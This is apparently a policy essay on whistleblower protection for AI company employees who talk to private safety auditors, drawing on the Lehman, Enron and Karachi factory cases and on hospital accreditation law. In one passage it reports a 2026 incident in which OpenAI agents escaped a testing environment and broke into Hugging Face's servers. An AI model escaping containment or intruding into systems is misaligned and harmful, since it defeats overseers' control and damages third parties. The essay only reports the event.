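*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence an outside reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, record how it carries out its policies. Operational sources include staff interviews, casual conversations and sitting in on meetings. Technical sources include system logs, test results and access to the models. A reviewer who sees only the structural tier may not notice that practice has drifted from policy, and procedural documents leave out unwritten norms and much of what staff know. The paper offers companies three increasingly ambitious approaches, and all but the most minimal include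 staff interviews.

If the framework promises a particular test before each release, the auditor can fairly easily detect a missing one by asking for the result. But suppose the testing team spent two weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of the last model and only one afternoon on the new one. Both tests produce results files in the same format, perhaps with the same reassuring score. The auditor may not know, as the team does, that the new model was barely tested.

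Vague commitments make this worse. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of the framework of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Because this step is optional, an auditor can't find the company in breach for skipping it, but staff could say whether the company ever seeks such input.

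The company also has some control over which records the auditor sees. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI gave information about the incident to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In a letter to OpenAI that September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only one week of the operation. That investigation was voluntary, whereas an auditor under the Illinois Act will have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. But the auditor must know that a record exists to ask for it, and an employee can tell the auditor where to look.

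Interviews can bring out concerns that forms miss. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) describes a field study at a global management consulting firm, where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 first sessions, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern; the figure depends on how high a rating counted as favourable. The study covers one firm and no auditors, but it suggests that someone who read only the survey forms would have missed substantive concerns.

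Company records may well be better evidence than anyone's memory of what ran and when, and a sceptic could argue that AI companies keep unusually good ones. A log of computing jobs, for example, would show that the second test took an afternoon, and no employee would have to take a risk to produce it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors automate their procedures where they can and monitor fast-changing systems continuously. Such evidence is much less useful for finding out whether the head of safety can delay a release. Reading everyone's messages would not fully solve this problem because, as Homewood and colleagues warn, staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

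Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews, model internals and governance records. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, even a good auditor therefore has to take some of the company's information on trust, and candid employees are one of the few checks on that information.

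### How afraid are AI employees?

Homewood and colleagues count self-censorship among the significant limitations of outside reviews, and give psychological, organisational and legal reasons for it. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, think that speaking up will change nothing, or want to keep a very well-paid job. A team can also develop a code of silence, particularly when its members all gain from the same outcome. The paper cites an experiment in which groups with a shared reward acted dishonestly together, and suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Legal worries include breaching a confidentiality agreement. Staff may also worry that a review will show that the company knew of a potential harm and did nothing, which could help someone prove negligence in court.

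A ban on retaliation would address only some of these reasons. It would help an engineer who fears her manager, and it could help with confidentiality agreements if the legislature wrote it to override them. It would not help an engineer who expects the company to ignore the audit, or one who owns shares and wants the release to go ahead. Homewood and colleagues therefore recommend measures besides whistleblower protection, including credibly anonymous interviews, clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover, and bonuses for compliance.

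The best-known pressure on AI staff has been financial. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce the agreement.

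A later dispute bears more directly on auditors. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Two days later the company fired three safety researchers, as recounted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

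Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Mikita Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she calls an accident caused by the company's IT error.

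OpenAI disputes their version. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it says an investigation found all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

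Employees who remain at OpenAI may not be able to tell either, and their candour depends on what they believe. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that discussion of the firings was making current staff "afraid to speak". The researchers are not neutral about the effect of their own dismissals, but the fear they describe is plausible even on OpenAI's account. If someone whose job was to talk to an outside investigator can be fired over how they handled information, colleagues without that role will probably want to say as little as possible. If Korbak's account is right, California's recipient lists would not protect his conversations with METR.

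Reports from elsewhere in the industry vary. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes some leading companies as supporting legal protections and publishing their whistleblowing policies, and others as having a reputation for cracking down on dissenters. One company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal reporting channels. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that Google DeepMind staff in London object to legally binding limits on what they may say about AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25 per cent for its "speak-up culture" because the framework refers to a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity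 nor freedom from retaliation. The grade covers only the framework's text, and a company could make those promises elsewhere.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity. This is weak evidence about audits. The agency published the survey on its own blog, "AI workers" can include many people who have never worked for a frontier developer, and the question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety. People may also behave differently in front of their colleagues than alone with an auditor.

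An anonymous survey that AIWI has worked on with Coventry University may provide better evidence. It covers barriers to speaking up and is open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. AIWI plans to publish a report. AIWI has also documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, and finds that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. This is consistent with people fearing exposure, but the cases don't show how many people stayed silent.

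Fear of retaliation may limit what employees tell private auditors. The main reason to doubt this is that AI researchers seem unusually outspoken and can usually find another job. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, and in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding a right to warn the public. But many of the best-known critics had left their companies, or were leaving, when they spoke. An auditor needs current employees who know about recent events, and they could lose unvested shares or be punished by a manager. The consulting study also found that people who raised concerns often softened them or deflected responsibility, to a degree that depended on whether the arrangement for listening seemed legitimate. An auditor may therefore interview everyone on the list and still hear a very mild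 version of events.

### Do the recipient lists change what people say?

Neither of California's main whistleblower sections clearly protects an employee who talks to the auditor, and in Illinois only the untested section 15(e) may protect her. The main federal bill has a similar gap. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, so the same gap could become law that way.

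Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill's short list of permitted recipients as a safeguard for trade secrets, and accept that it leaves out the media and watchdog groups. Their argument is reasonable for newspapers, but it applies poorly to an auditor the company has hired, because the auditor needs confidential material to do the job and the company can bind the auditor to secrecy.

A gap in the Labor Code could affect how engineers behave even though few of them have read it. Some will find out about the gap anyway. In Illinois, the notices of rights that covered employees receive will probably follow section 20 and omit the auditor. Company lawyers who prepare staff for interviews will know the law better still. A ban on retaliation also deters the employer, whether or not the engineer knows about it, because it makes dismissal riskier and more expensive.

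Still, it's unclear how much more freely AI employees would talk if the law protected them, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Retaliation is hard to prove even where it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who watched that dispute might reasonably doubt that any law would help them.

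### Why not copy in the Attorney General?

An employee who wants protection could send her concern to the auditor and copy the Attorney General. The copy is easy to send, and in California it is a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that the company broke the law. This is good advice for an engineer who knows that a required test is missing and has decided to report it. If every concern were like hers, the lack of protection for reports to auditors would do audits little harm.

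Even for her, sending the state a copy offers less protection than it seems to. A retaliation claim generally requires that the employer knew about, or at least suspected, the protected report. If the company learns only of the message to the auditor, it can say it fired her for that message and did not know she had also written to the state. To avoid this, she would have to tell her employer that she had reported to the Attorney General, which is a much bigger step than talking to an auditor.

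Many remarks that could help an auditor would never go into a report to the Attorney General. An engineer may feel that a safety review was rushed, or notice that a colleague stopped raising objections after a reorganisation. She has no reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or created a catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General would see her remark as an accusation she can't support. An auditor can treat it as a lead, and has reason to ask for the records if two people on other teams mention something similar.

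An interview produces no message that the engineer could copy to the state, so she would have to write up her answers afterwards and send them. She would have to include answers that seem trivial to her and matter only because the auditor has read the minutes. Few people would do this after a routine conversation, and a company might well treat it as a hostile act.

Government offices may also struggle to judge the reports they receive. Bullock and Arnold think it is unrealistic to expect agencies to keep up with AI, and note that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend private auditing partly because it avoids relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and capacity.

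Private auditors don't necessarily know more about AI than a government office. Homewood and colleagues rate the AI expertise of big accounting firms, consultancies, security auditors and law firms as low. They rate that of evaluation firms such as METR as high, but those firms had no experience of compliance reviews. A state could hire the same specialists, and unlike an auditor, it can sue. Bullock and Arnold point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012. A government office can evidently make good use of insiders if it has specialist staff and pays for information.

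A warning about a model due for release next week should go to the state or to a manager with the power to stop the release, because the auditor may not be back for months. But concerns that affect the audit need to reach the auditor first. If an engineer mentions a missing test in March, the auditor can look for it before signing the report in April. If she tells only the Attorney General, the auditor may certify substantial compliance before anyone reads her complaint. The Illinois audit provisions do not require the Attorney General to pass complaints on to auditors.

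The state also cannot rely on the audit report to learn what employees told the auditor, because in Illinois the developer redacts the state's copy. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report only "in some cases". An employee who wants both the auditor and the state to know something may therefore have to tell each directly.

### What can an auditor conclude from silence?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much candour could matter. Suppose five people know of a breach and each independently tells the auditor with probability *p*. The chance that all five stay silent is (1 − *p*)^5, so the auditor hears of the breach with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5.

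Suppose also that there was a 20 per cent chance of a breach before the audit, that nobody reports a breach that didn't happen, and that the auditor has no other evidence. If the auditor hears nothing, the remaining chance of a breach is

0.2 × (1 − *p*)^5 ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *p*)^5 + 0.8].

| How the five people behave | Chance that the auditor hears of a breach | Chance of a breach if the auditor hears nothing |
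|---|---|---|
| Each speaks independently, *p* = 0.02 | 10% | 18% |
| Each speaks independently, *p* = 0.04 | 18% | 17% |
| Each speaks independently, *p* = 0.2 | 67% | 8% |
| All speak (probability 0.2) or none does | 20% | 17% |
| In half of companies nobody speaks; in the rest each speaks independently, *p* = 0.4 | 46% | 12% |

When *p* is 0.02, an audit in which nobody reports a breach lowers the chance of one only from 20 to 18 per cent, so it gives almost no reassurance. When *p* is 0.2, the chance falls to 8 per cent. A law that only doubled *p* from 0.02 to 0.04 would help the auditor catch more breaches, but it would not make an audit without reports much more reassuring. The auditor's chance of hearing about a breach also depends on how many people know of it. If twenty people knew, that chance would be 33 per cent even at *p* = 0.02.

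The assumption that people decide independently is unrealistic. The five probably share a manager, hold the same company's shares and have heard about the same dismissals. If they all speak or all stay silent, the auditor is no better off than with one witness. If each has a 20 per cent chance of talking, the auditor then has only a 20 per cent chance of hearing anything. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which the average employee is just as candid but fear is concentrated in half of the companies. Interviewing more people at a company where employees are afraid then adds very little. A believable ban on retaliation might add a lot by reassuring all of them at once.

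Employees may also be most afraid to speak at the companies with the most to hide, since managers who skip tests have more reason to discourage questions. In the model, the result depends only on how open staff are at companies with a breach, because staff elsewhere have nothing to report. An auditor who found employees at most developers fairly open might assume that *p* was 0.2 everywhere and estimate the remaining risk at 8 per cent. If *p* was only 0.02 at the companies with breaches, the correct figure would be 18 per cent.

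## What has happened when employees told private auditors about wrongdoing?

An employee's report helps an audit only if the auditor acts on it. At the energy company Enron in 2001 and the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, employees reported serious accounting concerns to the outside auditor, and neither auditor did much about them. Both companies went bankrupt within months. At Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi that burned in 2012, the problem seems instead to have been that workers had good reason to keep quiet when auditors came.

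A duty not to retaliate could make employees more willing to speak up, but it can't help when an auditor hears a warning and doesn't pursue it, which is mostly what went wrong at Lehman.

### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Banks often borrow for a few days by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back, an arrangement called a repo. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. Under an internal policy called Repo 105, Lehman booked some repos as sales. It used the cash to pay down other debts and bought the securities back days later. It did this most heavily at the end of each quarter, so its published accounts, which did not disclose the practice, made the bank look smaller and less indebted than it was for the rest of the quarter.

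Matthew Lee was the senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet. On 16 May 2008 he hand-delivered a letter to senior managers with six allegations about the bank's accounts and controls, none of which concerned Repo 105. He told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2010 that he had discussed the letter with the chief risk officer on 19 May 2008, and with the general counsel and the head of internal audit on 21 May. On 22 May somebody pulled him out of a conference call and fired him on the spot.

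Lehman gave its board a milder account. According to the papers for its *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008), managers had already decided to eliminate Lee's job in that month's round of cuts when he sent the letter, and he and the bank had since agreed on the terms of his departure. It's hard for an outsider to tell which account is right, because a company can use job cuts as a pretext to remove a critic, but genuine cuts sometimes include critics too.

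Lee stayed for about two more weeks and had more meetings with internal audit. He told the House that he was angry that nobody was acting on his letter, so he drafted a second one about matters outside his own job. His lawyer condensed it into an email that mentioned Repo 105, which was sent on 10 June. On 12 June Lee met two Ernst & Young partners, William Schlich and Hillary Hansen. Lehman's general counsel and head of internal audit attended the start of the meeting, then left the three alone.

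Lee told the partners that Lehman had used Repo 105 to move $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of May. Hansen recorded the figure in her notes and wrote that the assets came back about five days later. Lee had the impression that the auditors already knew about the practice, though probably not the amount. The $50 billion was about 28 times the $1.8 billion that typically counted as material under Lehman's own rule for reopening closed accounts, which set the threshold at a 0.1 change in the bank's net leverage.

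Schlich and Hansen asked Gerard Reilly, a senior Lehman finance executive, about the figure. He said he knew nothing about it, and they did not pursue it further. On 13 June, the day after the interview, Schlich took part in an update to the board's audit committee on the investigation into Lee's concerns. The committee's chairman had asked to hear every allegation Lee made, but Schlich did not mention Repo 105 then or at the committee's meeting on 8 July. On 10 July, Ernst & Young signed a clean review of the quarter's accounts. On 22 July, with Ernst & Young present, Lehman's head of internal audit told the committee that the review of Lee's letter had found no material issues. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

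Schlich later told the bankruptcy court's examiner that he did not recall Lee saying anything about Repo 105. He said Ernst & Young had checked whether Lehman's written policy fitted the accounting rules, a review he called "theoretical", but had not looked at how much the bank used the policy or when. In 2007 Lehman had twice given the firm a document with Repo 105 totals of $24.5 billion for November 2006 and $29.3 billion for February 2007. Schlich did not know whether anyone had asked for newer figures.

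An email Schlich sent colleagues on 5 June, a week before he met Lee, may help to explain this. He wrote that the whistleblower's letter was "on its face pretty ugly" but that he was confident it should not cause significant problems for the accounts. An auditor who already believes that is likely to treat a new allegation as another item to close.

The examiner concluded that there was enough evidence to bring malpractice claims against Ernst & Young, including one for failing to tell the audit committee what Lee had said. He did not decide whether they would succeed. City A.M.'s *Whistleblower in Lehman fight* reports the firm's reply that Lehman's management had investigated the allegations in the May letter and found them baseless. But the May letter did not mention Repo 105. Lee had raised it with the auditors, and the results that Lehman presented to its audit committee did not cover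 it.

New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young in 2010. According to Reuters' *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015), the firm settled for $10 million, after agreeing to pay investors $99 million in a class action. In Accounting Today's *Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit*, a spokeswoman said there were "no findings of wrongdoing".

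A non-retaliation duty would have changed very little of what Lee told the auditors. Lehman had already fired him, and he spoke to them anyway, in private, about a matter outside his job. He had spent years at Arthur Young, one of the firms that became Ernst & Young, and told the House that he felt loyal to it. Most employees will not have that kind of tie to an auditor.

The duty might have helped earlier, with other people. Lee testified that Repo 105 was well known inside the bank. Martin Kelly, who became Lehman's financial controller in December 2007, discussed the accounting for it with Schlich soon afterwards. Kelly was uncomfortable with the programme, but he told the examiner he could not recall whether he had said so to Ernst & Young. Kelly still had his job, and legal protection might persuade a senior employee in his position to be a bit more forthcoming.

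Much of this could happen at an AI developer. An auditor could read the company's safety framework, agree that it is well drafted, and never ask how often staff follow it. Such a review would be hard to defend under the Illinois Act, which requires the auditor to describe material deviations from the rules. But accounting had much more settled standards in 2008 than AI auditing has now. Those standards included an instruction to take evidence of fraud by senior managers to the audit committee, and Lee's warning still did not reach the committee.

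### Enron, 2001

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounting for a group of partnerships. She also contacted James Hecker, an audit partner at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of law school course materials, lists the memo Hecker wrote for Andersen's files, dated 21 August, under the title "Client Accounting Inquiry".

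An Andersen spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices* that the firm then notified Enron's general counsel, who replied that the law firm Vinson & Elkins was investigating. This was more than Ernst & Young did at Lehman, and a general counsel is a reasonable person to tell about suspected accounting problems. But it left the matter with the company. It also gave the general counsel a reason to wonder which employee had been talking to the auditor, and he may have soon guessed it was Watkins, since she had raised the same concerns with Lay.

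On 24 August, three days after Hecker's memo, a Vinson & Elkins lawyer emailed Enron about how to handle the employee who had made "the sensitive report". The email, *Confidential Employee Matter* (Jordan, 2001), is a rare record of what an employer's lawyers say in private about a whistleblower, but it concerns her report to the company and does not mention Andersen.

Most of the advice would have protected Watkins. Jordan recommended giving her the transfer she had asked for, with similar pay and responsibilities, and telling the people she had accused not to treat her adversely. He also suggested naming an officer she could contact if she thought the company was retaliating. This would have helped Enron too, because case law suggested that she would then have to report any retaliation, and give the company a chance to fix it, before she could quit and sue. He added that Enron should probably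 withhold this assurance, at least for a while, if there was any chance that it might later fire her for making the report.

Jordan then set out the risks of dismissing someone who reports improper accounting. "Texas law does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers," he wrote, though he thought the state's supreme court might rule differently in another case. A dismissed employee could still claim that the company fired her for refusing to take part in an illegal act. That claim would let her lawyers demand Enron's accounting records and would probably go before a jury. She might also go to a government agency.

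The lawyer's email is the best evidence in any of these cases that a ban on retaliation could change what employers do. Texas had no clear ban, but the company's lawyer still recommended treating the employee carefully because of a possible related lawsuit. A firm legal rule should make that advice stronger. However, this is only one email, and another lawyer might have concluded from the same law that the company could fire her.

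Enron did not dismiss Watkins, but she testified in court in 2006 that she later learned the company had looked into firing her (Los Angeles Times, 2006). She also admitted that she had improperly sold Enron shares in August and October 2001. A company defending itself against a retaliation claim would certainly have brought up those sales, although they have no bearing on whether she was right about the partnerships.

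Vinson & Elkins investigated with Andersen's help, although Watkins's concerns were about work that both firms had been involved in. She told the court that the firms were "reviewing their own work". Vinson & Elkins accepted that the accounting was "creative and aggressive" but found that it was not "inappropriate from a technical standpoint". Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Even section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the scandal, does not clearly protect a report like the one Watkins made to Andersen.

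The same conflict could arise in AI audits without any of the financial ties that Illinois forbids. Suppose an auditor certifies in 2028 that a developer has complied with its framework, and in 2029 an engineer tells the auditor that the company was skipping tests in 2028. The auditor then has to consider whether its own certificate was wrong, and may be too ready to accept the company's explanation.

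An engineer in California who speaks only to an auditor is also in roughly the position Watkins was in under Texas law. The company's lawyers might advise caution, as Jordan did, but she can't count on it.

### Ali Enterprises, 2012

According to the *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a group that campaigns for garment workers, the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi on 20 August 2012. The certificate was for SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes safety. On 11 September the factory caught fire and almost 260 people died. The group's leaflet *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* adds that a subcontractor in Pakistan had carried out the audit for RINA.

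RINA defended itself by saying that the factory complied with the standard when the auditors visited. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said that photographs taken after the fire appeared to show conditions very different from those at the audit about two months earlier. Aleem Ahmed, one of the workers quoted in the leaflet, said that fire extinguishers were there only on the days when auditors came.

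If Ahmed is right, the auditors could have honestly recorded extinguishers that were gone a day later. Almost any worker there could have told them about this, but some survivors said they had been coached to lie to inspectors about their conditions, under threat of dismissal. The organisation behind the standard said that two inspectors had spent four days at the plant and that managers had known they were coming. Khalid Nadvi, an expert on monitoring at the University of Manchester, said in a news article archived by News Sniffer that factories often know when inspectors are coming and that "you have workers being coached what to say."

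The evidence about what workers told the auditors is thinner than the evidence from Lehman and Enron. It comes from survivors' later accounts, some published by campaigners seeking compensation and tougher rules for auditors. *Responsibility Outsourced* (Finnegan 2013) uses the fire as a case study in "twenty years of failure". It was written for the American union federation AFL-CIO, and unions have their own reasons to prefer other ways of policing factories. In 2018, Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* announced a complaint to an Italian government body, accusing RINA of relying on a deficient and incorrect audit report. The complainants were still asking RINA to publish the report, and without it outsiders can't check what workers said in their interviews or how carefully they were questioned.

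Workers at Ali Enterprises had a stronger reason to speak than most AI engineers will have, because their own lives were at risk. If the accounts of coaching are accurate, fear of losing their jobs outweighed it. A threat of dismissal should frighten AI engineers less, though they may have unvested shares to lose.

An AI company would have to mislead an auditor in different ways than a factory does. A factory can put out fire extinguishers for the day, but a developer can't easily do the same with last year's computing logs. It could make a safety committee that seldom meets look busy during the month of the audit, though the committee's members would know. It could also have lawyers prepare the staff. Some preparation is legitimate, since employees need to know what is confidential and what the auditor may see. But a lawyer who tells them to "answer only the question asked" makes it less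 likely that the auditor will hear about the committee, even though this is ordinary legal advice.

### Do safer interviews find more?

Factory auditors have dealt with coached workers for decades. Nike wrote in its 2004 corporate responsibility report that falsified records of wages and hours were common in Chinese factories, and that managers coached workers to deceive auditors. The report is quoted in an article reproduced in International Labor Rights Forum's *Why ethical sourcing means show and tell*.

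In the same article, Daryl Brown, an executive at the fashion group Liz Claiborne, says that a few years earlier auditors could discover altered records just by interviewing workers. Then factories started coaching the workers. The company responded with unannounced audits, and sometimes had to interview workers away from the factory or use surveillance to find out the truth.

This suggests that interviews work best while the company doesn't expect them to matter. If AI auditors begin to find breaches by talking to staff, developers will put more effort into preparing staff for interviews. The survivors in Karachi described a threat, so a non-retaliation duty would help here if it covered threats made before an interview as well as punishment afterwards.

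Brown's account is still a practitioner's judgement. It does not compare what workers said inside the factory with what they said outside it, so it can't be used to estimate how many more breaches private interviews uncover. A better test would randomly choose some audits to use off-site interviews, then count the problems that records or later inspections confirmed. Counting complaints alone could mislead, because workers who feel safe may also raise more grievances that are mistaken or minor.

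An auditor who interviews people at a large workplace and hears no complaints should suspect a problem with the interviews before concluding that everyone is content. The New York Times reported that a clothing factory called Rosita received the top grade in all 12 major categories of an inspection, with the note "No complaints from the workers". Ten months later, its workers rampaged through the building, accusing managers of breaking promises on raises, bonuses and overtime pay. Some said that guards had beaten or sexually harassed them. Some of what they described may have happened after the inspection.

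Off-site interviews would probably help less at an AI developer than at a factory. They keep managers from seeing who meets with the auditors, but when only a few people know a fact, the audit report can still reveal the source. In that case, a rule against punishing the source may matter more than where the interview took place.

### Who finds fraud?

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits.

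The 16.5 per cent figure covers only internal audits, so the comparison doesn't show how much fraud private outside auditors such as Ernst & Young find. Ganz and Koch take both figures from a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal on private accountability and AI. They don't give the sample, period or country for the underlying cases, so readers of the guide can't tell which industries the figures describe.

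At most, the figures show how often someone's report brought a fraud to light. They don't measure the effect of legal protection. Some of the people who reported may have had no protection, and some may not have been employees, since customers and suppliers also report fraud. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to compare similar workplaces with and without protection, or the same workplaces before and after a law changed.

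Percentages like these normally cover only detected frauds. Suppose a group of companies had 1,000 frauds and detected 200 of them, 80 through whistleblowers and 33 through internal audits. Whistleblowers would account for 40 per cent of the detected frauds but only 8 per cent of all frauds, and internal audits for 16.5 per cent and about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real total, so if whistleblowers exposed 40 per cent of detected frauds, their share of all frauds could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40 per cent.

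Cases are also hard to classify. If an engineer tells an auditor about a skipped test and the auditor confirms it from the logs, either could get credit for the discovery. A table that lists whistleblowers and audits as competing sources can't show how well they work together, which is what matters for a law that protects people who talk to auditors.

Ganz and Koch may still be right that insiders are especially important in AI. Fraud usually costs somebody money, and that person may eventually notice. A skipped safety test may have no victim for years, or ever, so fewer people outside the company could raise the alarm. This is a better argument for protecting AI employees than the 40 per cent figure.

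### When the auditor hears but does not act

In the earlier example, five employees knew of a breach and the auditor acted on any report. If the auditor follows up only half of the breaches it hears about, and each employee speaks independently with probability 0.2, the audit exposes the breach 34 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent. A clean audit report should then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach from 20 per cent to only 14 per cent, rather than to 8 per cent.

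A careless auditor also makes a non-retaliation duty less useful. If the duty doubled each employee's chance of speaking from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of exposing the breach would rise from 10 to 18 per cent with an auditor who always acted, but only from 5 to 9 per cent with one who acted half the time. It would not rise at all with an auditor who treated every report as Ernst & Young treated Lee's.

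The two problems probably make each other worse. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act the "primary deterrent to whistleblowing". They offer no evidence that it deters people more than fear of retaliation does, but it would still matter. An engineer who watched a colleague take a serious concern to the auditor, and then read a clean report, would have little reason to take even a small risk by reporting something the following year.

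## Which laws already protect employees who talk to private inspectors?

Hospital law has the closest models. California and Oregon protect hospital staff who report to private accreditors, which check hospitals against published standards. Federal law protects reports to another kind of private safety organisation. Aviation, accounting and British employment law each address part of the same problem. There is almost no evidence on whether any of these laws made employees more candid.

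The best-known American accreditor, the Joint Commission, is an independent non-profit organisation whose surveyors visit hospitals and talk to staff. Hospitals pay for the surveys, and a hospital that fails can lose federal Medicare and Medicaid funding. A surveyor is therefore a fairly good analogy for an AI auditor. But the Joint Commission sets the standards for the hospitals it accredits, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework.

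### The therapist who answered a surveyor

A case from Illinois shows what can happen without such a law. Mark Turner had worked as a respiratory therapist at Memorial Medical Center since 1983. According to his complaint, as summarised in the court's opinion in *Turner v. Memorial Medical Center* (FindLaw), he spoke to a Joint Commission surveyor on 28 September 2006, with one of the hospital's vice-presidents in the room. Under the Commission's standard, staff should update a patient's electronic chart immediately after giving care. Turner truthfully told the surveyor that his department let therapists update charts at any point in the shift, and said this put patients at risk. He alleged that Memorial fired him for it six days later.

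No court decided whether that was true. Turner sued under the Illinois common-law rule that an employer may not fire someone in violation of a "clearly mandated public policy", and the trial judge threw the case out before hearing evidence. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed in 2009, holding that "patient safety" was too general to count as such a policy because employers need to know in advance which firings are illegal.

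The trial judge had also found that the Joint Commission's standards were not Illinois law, so they could not express the state's public policy. The Supreme Court did not need to settle this, because Turner's complaint had not cited a particular standard. The court noted that state rules required hospital records to be "accurate, timely and complete", but he had not relied on those rules either, so a better-drafted complaint might have survived.

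If an AI engineer in Illinois told the auditor about a skipped test and had to rely on the common law, she would start from a stronger position than Turner because she could cite the developer's statutory duty to follow its framework. If she had said only that the head of safety has no real power to delay a release, a judge could find that too general, as the court found "patient safety". People answering an auditor's questions don't usually work out which statute their answer concerns.

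One appellate judge in Turner's case thought state policy should encourage health professionals to speak truthfully about patient safety, but even he wrote of speaking "to State regulatory agencies", and the Joint Commission is not one.

### What the hospital rules cover

| Law or rule | Private body | What it protects | What the employee can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Health and Safety Code section 1278.5 | Any body responsible for accrediting or evaluating the facility | Reports, and cooperation with an investigation | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, other remedies a court thinks warranted |
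| Oregon ORS 441.181 | Private accreditation organisations | Nursing staff's reports, and information given to an investigation | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, legal costs, punitive damages |
| Federal patient safety law, 42 U.S.C. 299b-22(e) | Patient safety organisations | Good-faith reports, made directly or through the employer | Court order, reinstatement, back pay, restored benefits |
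| Joint Commission policy | The Joint Commission | Staff and doctors' reports about safety or quality of care | No right to sue under the policy itself |

California's law on health facilities is the best model for AI. According to the text on FindLaw, a facility may not retaliate against a worker who has presented a "grievance, complaint, or report" to a body responsible for "accrediting or evaluating the facility". A separate clause protects anyone who "initiated, participated, or cooperated in" such a body's investigation of the quality of care. The law protects both a nurse who writes to the accreditor unprompted and one who answers its questions.

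Turner would have had a much better case in California. The hospital's lawyers might have argued that the cooperation clause did not cover him because a routine survey is not an "investigation". But he also told the surveyor that the hospital was endangering patients, which sounds like a report, and the statute does not require reports to be in writing.

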